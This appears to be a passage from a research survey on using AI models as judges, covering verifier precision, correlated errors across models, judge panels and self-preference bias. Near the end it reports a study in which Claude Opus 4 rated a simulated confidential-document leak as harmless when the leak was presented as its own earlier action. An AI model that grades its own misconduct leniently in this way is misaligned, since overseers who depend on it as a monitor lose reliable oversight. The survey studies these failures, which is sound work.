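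Finding a flaw in an answer can be harder than writing the answer, because a reader has to search every step. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an error-finding system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found expert-confirmed mistakes in all of them, though the main results still held after correction (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*). The system also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed.

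### What happens when a model checks itself

The most direct test of premise 2 is to ask a model to reconsider its own answer without giving it any new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. More recent results depend heavily on the task and on the quality of the first answers.

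Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning). The net effect follows from two rates:

Change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

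The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. When more of the first answers are right, revision needs a lower harm rate to break even at the same recovery rate. Two of the models had a recovery rate of 35%, but revision helped one and hurt the other. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers on BoolQ but lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right. It needed a harm rate of 4.2% to break even.

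Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that self-correction produced a net gain on every benchmark when they pooled results from their five models. The gain was by far the largest on SAT problems, where self-checking removed about 66% of errors on average and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On two sets of difficult general questions, the highest share was 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, which corrected 12.75% of its answers on the same questions and so had a slight net loss. Within one of the sets, revision tended to help more on the types of task that two other models rated as easier to check (correlation 0.65).

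One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for a Qwen3 coding model on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively produced none of that gain. These classifier results are exploratory, since Zhang could not confirm for every case that the training and test questions were separate.

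### A verdict as evidence

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful if the pipeline gives its verdicts the right weight. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by the likelihood ratio τ/f, which is 4.5 in the running example. The judge in that example rejects 10% of right candidates and 80% of wrong ones, so a rejection divides those odds by eight and lowers the probability that a candidate is right from 30% to about 5%.

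Asking the same judge again does not necessarily add evidence. Suppose a quarter of wrong answers fool the judge on four calls out of five and the rest never do, which gives a false acceptance rate f of 0.2. A majority vote over many calls will accept that whole quarter, so f rises to 0.25. If the true acceptance rate τ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 at the same time, the likelihood ratio τ/f falls from 4.5 to 3.8. Iyengar proves that repeated calls lower the precision ceiling whenever they multiply false acceptances by more than true ones. Repeated calls to real judges lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

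### When to overturn a majority

The number of samples that agree on an answer is also evidence, and a judge should overrule a majority only if its own evidence is stronger. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, turned this into a condition. Let p(v) be the probability that an answer with v votes is right, and ρ(v) = p(v)/(1 − p(v)) the corresponding odds. A judge's acceptance justifies replacing a majority answer that has v_m votes with a challenger that has v_c votes if:

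τ/f > ρ(v_m) / ρ(v_c)

They estimated the odds from small models that answered each GSM8K problem four times. Answers with one, two and three votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time. In a three-to-one split, the odds of being right are therefore about 3.5 for the majority answer and about 0.11 for the single dissenting answer, so the threshold for overruling the majority is 32.4.

This threshold is higher than necessary because it compares the challenger's updated odds with the majority's original odds. Two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority. When the calculation includes this, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed p(v_m)/p(v_c).

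| Votes | Bar set by Agrawal and colleagues | Bar when only one answer can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the running example, the judge's acceptance of the challenger has a ratio of 4.5, which is enough to break a tie but not to overturn either kind of majority. If the judge also rejected the majority answer, and the two verdicts were independent, the combined ratio would be 4.5 × 8 = 36, enough for any of these splits. In practice, both verdicts often rest on the same reading of the problem, so the true ratio would be lower.

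Agrawal and colleagues then tested judges on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, which draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam. If all four samples gave the same answer, the system returned it without calling a judge. Otherwise the judge received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. In the structured version, the judge had to quote every fact a solution used, check every condition and declare the solution sound or flawed. The system then returned the answer with the most votes among those judged sound, or the majority answer if none was. In the free-form version, the judge reasoned without a set format and either chose an answer or declined to choose.

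The table gives accuracy, with the number of wrong majority answers repaired and right ones lost in brackets.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Generator judges itself, structured | 85.1% (18 repaired, 57 lost) | 54.1% (28, 50) | 21.8% (33, 50) |
| gpt-oss-120b judges, structured | 93.5% (61, 2) | 62.3% (59, 1) | 27.5% (28, 1) |
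| gpt-oss-120b judges, free-form | 94.1% (67, 1) | 66.0% (99, 5) | 36.7% (98, 0) |
| Perfect selector | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Self-judging failed because the generators discarded correct majority answers more often than they repaired wrong ones. Their acceptances had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too low to overturn any majority under either version of the bar. In one problem, a worker earned 4 dollars for each mowing after the first four. The generator quoted that condition correctly and then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

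The ratios for gpt-oss-120b were 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9. The 11.8 was on MATH-500, where Agrawal and colleagues had calculated a much higher bar of 27.9 for overturning three-to-one majorities. Yet when the structured version overturned five such majorities, all five changes were repairs. Five cases are weak evidence, but they fit the lower bar better.

These results are good evidence for using strong judges, but weaker evidence for premise 2. The judge had 117 billion parameters, while the generators had 4 to 12 billion. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well the judge would have done answering the problems itself. If it would have beaten every selector, the gains came from a better solver, and a user might do better to ask it directly. The judge had also helped screen half of the problems, which were altered versions of existing ones, but its gains held on the unaltered half.

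The free-form judge increased token use by 21% on GSM8K, 49% on MATH-500 and 69% on JEEBench, compared with taking four samples alone. The structured version increased it by 44%, 83% and 100%, and repaired less. Its weakness was in recognizing correct solutions as problems got harder. It declared 87% of correct solutions sound on GSM8K, 61% on MATH-500 and 25% on JEEBench.

### Letting evidence limit the judge

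When a better judge is not available, a pipeline can restrict what the existing one may overrule. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad call their version evidence-locked selection. For questions answered from documents, an answer counts as supported if its exact words appear in the retrieved text. The system works down this list:

1. If the majority answer is supported, return it.
2. Otherwise, return the judge's choice if that is supported.
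3. Otherwise, return a new answer that the verifier has worked out, if that is supported.
4. Otherwise, return the majority answer.

The judge can rank answers that have equal support, but it cannot rank an unsupported answer above a supported one. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup, and one candidate might argue fluently that Qatar hosted it and that Qatar's capital is Dubai. If the majority answer is Doha and the documents contain the word "Doha", the candidate's answer cannot replace it, however highly the judge rates the reasoning.

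On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, majority voting got 15.3% right, an unrestricted judge 15.7% and the locked rule 17.3%. In a separate test of 30 questions, the majority got six right, the unrestricted judge three and the locked rule eight. The locked rule overruled the majority on eight of those 30 questions without losing a right answer. The differences in both tests are at most six questions, and the models were small. The rule added about five seconds per question. It also rejects correct paraphrases and can accept a wrong answer because its words occur somewhere in the text.

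Arithmetic problems have no documents to search, so the verifier derives its own answer with a consistency check, and the system returns that answer if it is readable. This raised accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems from 55.8% with majority voting to 58.2%, but the verifier did so by solving each problem again.

### Checking parts of an answer

Some answers can be checked in part but not as a whole. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-N to questions about medical images. The method draws 16 candidates and extracts their claims, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. Each candidate may assert a claim, deny it or leave it out. The system starts with the most common answer as the favourite, then runs the check expected to improve the final choice most per unit of budget. Each result raises the scores of candidates that agree with it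 and lowers those of candidates that disagree. The process repeats until the budget runs out or no check seems worth running.

In theory, checking individual claims can take far fewer checks than testing whole candidates. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six accurate checks identify the right one, while testing whole candidates takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of success. The measured gains over majority voting were only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four benchmarks, and on two of them the uncertainty range included zero. Each question had a limit of 16 units of checking. A structured lookup used 1 unit, a model's judgment of one claim used 4, and its judgment of a whole answer used 8.

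One obstacle was that a model's judgments of single claims barely separated right candidates from wrong ones. They scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to separate the two, while its judgments of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. A claim can be easy to check but useless for selection, for instance if every candidate names the right type of scan. The other obstacle was that often no candidate was right, as with 706 of the 1,333 questions that the majority got wrong on the benchmark with the hardest clinical cases.

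### Rejecting only for a confirmed error

One-sided verification suits searches in which right answers are rare and losing one is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues limit the share of right candidates that the judge may reject, say to 5%, and reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit. In the notation used here, they minimise f while keeping τ at 95% or above.

In their system, a proposer reads the whole solution, then progressively smaller pieces of it, and lists possible errors. A validator examines each alleged error 16 times, each time deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution only if the validator calls at least one error serious often enough to pass a set threshold. This design assumes that premise 2 also applies within checking, because confirming an error that somebody has pointed out doesn't require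 the search needed to find it. In a test with gpt-oss-120b, a serious alleged error outscored a non-serious one 90% of the time. When the same model judged whole solutions, a wrong solution outscored a right one only 68% of the time.

With the 5% limit, the method rejected 70% of wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, compared with 38% for a vote of 16 ordinary judgments. On research-level problems, it rejected 58%, compared with 36% for the vote. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the evaluation, so performance on new problems may be lower. On a third benchmark, the method used about 187,000 tokens per solution.

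A solution that passes has no confirmed error, which is a long way from being right. The expected number of solutions an expert must read to find one right one is:

1 + (1 − p)f / (pτ)

This is the inverse of the precision ceiling. If 5% of candidates are right, the research-level figures imply that the expert reads about 9 surviving solutions per right one, down from 14. That reduces the expert's work, but about 89% of the survivors would be wrong if the pipeline released them unread.

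### Abstaining

A selector can also return nothing. The success formula counts this as a failure, but returning nothing is useful whenever a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

On JEEBench, the free-form judge declined to choose on 68% of the questions where the four samples disagreed. At least one candidate was right in only 6% of those cases. When the judge did choose, it was right 98% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues returned the majority answer whenever the judge declined, so the system answered all 772 questions and got 283 right. If it had returned nothing in those cases, it would have answered 297 questions and got about 257 right, for an accuracy of 87% on the questions it answered instead of 37%.

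Abstaining would leave 475 questions unanswered. The majority would have got 26 of them right and about 449 wrong, so abstaining is the better policy here if a wrong answer does more than about 6% as much harm as a right one does good. About 40 wrong answers would remain. In 36 of them, all four samples had agreed on the same wrong answer, so the system never called the judge.

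## Errors that generator and selector share

Under premise 3, a judge's errors differ from the generator's, so a judge would have had a fair chance of catching the 36 wrong JEEBench answers on which all four samples agreed. But if the judge has the same misconception as the generator, it will approve the wrong answer however many times it checks.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A shared error is a mistake that the generator makes and the judge fails to detect. How often this happens depends on both models, so the false acceptance rate f in the success formula is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong and came from this particular generator. A judge can be accurate on answers from many models and still have a high f for the generator it is paired with.

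Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 20% of wrong answers in general, but 30% of this generator's errors are invisible to it. It accepts all of those and 20% of the rest, so f is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The precision ceiling falls from 0.66 to 0.47 on the ordinary task, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on the hard one. A stricter prompt can recover only part of this loss. Even if the judge caught every error that it is able to see, f would still be 0.30 and the ceiling on the ordinary task 0.56. (This calculation spreads the invisible errors evenly over tasks.)

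Good solvers tend to be good judges. But Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families. Average accuracy hides this difference. The researchers then measured how similar the written solutions of 12 models were. The more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more of its wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

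Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested the conditional rate directly. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each model then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. After the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The hypothetical rise from 0.20 to 0.44 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.1, near the low end of that range.

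A model might accept its own errors because it favors its own style or because it makes the same mistake again. Jin and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. When they hid a wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem from scratch, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. Separating the judge's context from the generator's, as Anthropic's grader does, would not prevent these repeated errors.

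Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. When the fresh answer differed from the original, the researchers had the model name the smallest visible difference between the two. In a new call, the model then examined the image for that feature alone, without seeing either answer. This revoked 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the true ones. This method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because it needs a second answer that differs from the first.

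Shared errors also undermine repeated revision. In a five-round loop, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved. At most 5.9% ended up right. These rates may not carry over to other pipelines, because the models are far weaker than the best of 2026 and reading medical images is hard for them.

### How often models make the same mistake

Larger surveys compare models' answers rather than their verdicts on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

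| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Two models can choose the same wrong option more often than chance because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that the models learned the same misconceptions from the same data. Whatever the cause, a judge that checks an answer by solving the question itself will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. If the judge also fails on half the questions the generator fails on, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers (f = 0.30). Exact agreement should be rarer on open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

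Kim and colleagues also estimated which factors predict how often two models agree on errors. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 points higher if the models had the same developer, and another 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where a common developer added only 2.2 points. Two strong models from competing companies can therefore agree on errors more often than two mediocre models from one company. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

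To measure similarity more carefully, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a score they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. The similarity score adjusts for chance agreement because accurate models often agree by both being right. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. Both would be right on 64%, and both would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity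 is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice test.

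The researchers call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference would produce the same pattern, because it marks answers correct when they match its own, and similar models make the same errors. Telling the judge to be impartial would therefore not remove the pattern.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The study compared stronger and weaker models from 2024, so it doesn't prove that the trend continues in later models. If it does, premise 3 becomes weaker while the remaining errors become harder for people to spot.

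### Judges built differently

If similar models share errors, a judge with a different design might not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no reasoning and return a probability for each permitted answer to a question, such as each grade on a rubric. The paper compared them with three ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 items that people had already graded, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

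On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models judging the same items gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of cases. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that grade to other items with the same criterion and the same human grade. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of these errors.

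An "error" here means a disagreement with human graders. On six of the seven sets graded on a scale, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The graders also disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's confident errors. Some of the shared errors therefore come from reading an incomplete rubric in the same way. These errors still mislead a pipeline meant to satisfy people, and a second judge using the same rubric would not reveal them.

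Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models as the second judge, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test items. Its main benefit was saving money, since it could match the best language model on most sets for less than half the cost. The judges shared the most errors on the verdicts where the decision model was most confident, which are the ones the cascade keeps.

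### Separating individual error from shared error

Two judges may accept the same false claim because each is often wrong or because they tend to be wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these causes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each of two models accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors on those claims. The share that both accept is:

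False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from shared error. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, so when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 49% of the time. If the first model is the generator and the second is the judge, f is 49%, even though the judge accepts only 20% of false claims overall.

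By the same formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the judge's error rate, from 20% to 10%, reduces false agreement to 6.3%. A more accurate judge can therefore help more than a less related one.

Gorbett and colleagues studied a related question in 15 open-weight models, training simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were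 paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and errors may be more correlated when a judge reads an answer that another model wrote to be convincing.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look like agreement on the truth. The method therefore gives only a minimum count of shared errors, which approaches zero for models that are wrong without contradicting themselves.

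### What a panel of judges is worth

The usual remedy for a fallible judge is a panel, and the classic argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

In the running example, a majority of nine independent judges would accept 99.9% of right answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. This would raise the ceiling from 66% to 96% on the ordinary task and from 19% to 73% on the hard one, gains that few other changes to a pipeline could match.

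The theorem fails if the voters make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, nine judges that always agree are as good as one. In between, as the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992, a majority can still beat a single voter, provided that the average correlation between votes is low enough. A formula from survey statistics turns that correlation into an effective number of votes:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

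Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. When judges are correlated, their errors cancel out more slowly, and the effective number is how many independent judges would give an equally noisy average. Eight judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

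*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. On the main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average correlation was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and the first five alone provided 90% of that. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the same judges had erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. Three of the tests below involve reasoning about short texts, and the fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better.

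| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Agreement among the judges was a much weaker signal of correctness than it appeared. On the main task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that recovered about a fifth on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

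Part of the correlation comes from the test, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct. By the same formula, ten human annotators would be equivalent to only about four to six independent votes. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine model judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

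The best member is also a demanding baseline for a panel, because without ground truth nobody knows which member is best. On the main task the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. Kohli uses this difference between the best judge and the average one to reconcile the result with earlier work that favoured panels of small models. A panel protects against picking a bad judge, but weaker members can outvote a good one. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

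A panel with few effective votes can still be the best option. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, reports that 21 judge configurations amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but together outperformed every individual judge. Two or three votes are better than one when the judges are of similar quality, though this system has to run 21 configurations to get them.

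Average correlation also does not show how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose three judges each accept half of a set of wrong answers, and any two of them share a quarter of the set. All three might accept the same quarter, or there might be no wrong answer that all three accept. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases, but requiring all three judges to accept an answer would let through a quarter of the errors in the first case and none in the second.

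*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models as generators on 330 problems from MATH-500 and found that all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but no vote or selector could have found a right answer to any of them among those models' attempts.

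Some methods try to correct a panel's verdicts by estimating the judges' shared error from a trusted reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that these methods fail without warning if the people or models that built the reference set share the judges' biases. It proposes a way to estimate that contamination, but every real panel it examined violated the estimate's assumptions.

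### When more judges help and when they do not

Iyengar also combined the eight judges that had accepted 50.7% of wrong answers on MATH-500 into a panel that decided by a majority of several calls. If the judges had been equally lenient and independent, at least six of the eight would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers. In fact, at least six accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, and a majority vote cannot correct errors that most of the judges share.

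Iyengar's condition for repeated calls to one judge also applies to panels. If T₁ and F₁ are the true and false acceptance rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k calls, the larger vote lowers the precision ceiling exactly when:

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Suppose that 60% of wrong answers are convincing and a single selector call accepts each of these 75% of the time, but accepts each of the other 40% only 5% of the time. One call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts all the convincing ones, which is 60%. The effect on the ceiling depends on how the calls treat right answers. Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the rest, voting accepts no more of them than one call does, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead each right answer is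 accepted by 60% of the calls, voting accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. Voting accepts more wrong answers in both cases, so a rise in false acceptances is not enough to show that voting lowers the ceiling.

Real judges produced both outcomes when Iyengar went from one call per candidate to nine:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
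| True acceptances multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | No change, about 72% | Up from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 with 4 candidates, +4.8 with 64 |

The extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems and did not help overall, but they raised it on 86% of GPQA's science questions. Both benchmarks used the same eight judges, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the panel's make-up. Average error rates were also a poor guide to the size of the gain. A forecast based on them put the gain on GPQA with 64 candidates at 10.0 points, about twice the real figure, because it did not account for how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

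If a judge call takes as much compute as generating a candidate, nine calls per candidate leave far fewer candidates to choose from, and the gain from the extra calls has to outweigh that loss. On a fixed compute budget, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best available plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, even though the extra calls do help on GPQA.

### What mixing model families buys

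Combining models from different developers is a common way to reduce shared error, but for generators the gain has been small. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B together gained 1.6 points on MATH rather than 5 because they struggled with many of the same problems. In Iyengar's data, their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both succeeded less than 5% of the time on 38 of the 128 problems.

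Estimates vary on how much a panel gains from using judges from different model families. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between two judges was only 0.05 higher when they came from the same family, and the three most correlated pairs were each made up of judges from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each family had fewer effective votes than the full panel of nine, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. *SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. At those correlations, the formula for effective votes gives a panel of any size at most 1.9 votes if all the judges come from one family, or 2.9 if each comes from a different one. Adding a model from another family also helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

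Defenders of mixed pipelines can reply that a judge is useful if it catches some errors the generator would miss, even if the two aren't independent. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when judge and generator came from different families, and the gains grew as the two models' solutions became less alike. Chen found that a diverse group of models beat repeated answers from one model when quality was matched, although combining models rarely beat the single best model.

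The running example shows how much partial independence might help. If a judge from another family halves the share of invisible errors, from 30% to 15%, f falls from 0.44 to 0.32. The ceiling on the ordinary task rises from 47% to 55%, a worthwhile gain for changing one setting. On the hard task it rises only from 10% to 13%, so about seven in eight accepted answers would still be wrong.

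## Self-preference

Choosing a judge from another model family also keeps the judge from grading its own work. Premise 4 holds that the selector is not swayed by who wrote a candidate or how it is presented. Self-preference, in which a judge rates its own or related models' output higher than the quality warrants, violates the first half of this premise. A judge may also often pick its own output without this bias, either because it makes the same errors as the generator and misses them or because the output is better.

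### Five things under one name

Studies of self-preference measure at least five different things. Sometimes a judge prefers its own answer because that answer is better. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one answer in each pair was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a competition mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time.

A judge can also prefer its own answer when that answer is wrong. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where only the other model was right. Both figures are possible because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one.

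A judge's ability to recognise its own text is separate from a preference for that text. It could recognise its own summaries and still mark them fairly, or favour them without any sign of who wrote them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise news summaries it had written.

Judges may also favour related models, including those trained on their output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small Mistral model on answers written by either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. When the two large models then judged the copies, each favoured those trained on its own answers.

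A judge may also be more lenient toward the same item when it is presented as the judge's own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) gives examples from a simulated office in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about the leak in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same leak appeared as its own earlier action.

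### Recognition or familiarity

Most of this research goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them, and that further training strengthened both tendencies. This suggests that judges identify their own work and reward it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) point out that a model may instead be favouring a style that it considers good and also writes in.

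Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a related explanation, also in 2024. They found that judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. A model's own output usually meets this condition, because the model generates it from likely words. A judge could therefore favour its own text just because the text has low perplexity.

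Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect across model families in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families, but no judge saw its own answers. Each judge favored answers from its own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The judges assigned a probability of about 50% to a typical word or word fragment in answers from their own family, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Adjusting for this familiarity shrank the family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else that models in a family share could be driving both.

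Preference leakage also fits the familiarity explanation. Li and colleagues report that judges favour the output of models trained on the judges' own answers, even though they have difficulty recognising it. Disguising a text to reduce bias might stop a judge from recognising it, but a judge that relies on familiarity will still favour any text of the kind it would have written.

### Separating bias from quality

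How often a judge votes for its own family's answers is weak evidence of bias, because those answers may be better. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, counting a tie as half a vote, and the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points relative to those judges. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would instead make Qwen look strongly biased (+16.0 points) and Yi look fair (−0.4).

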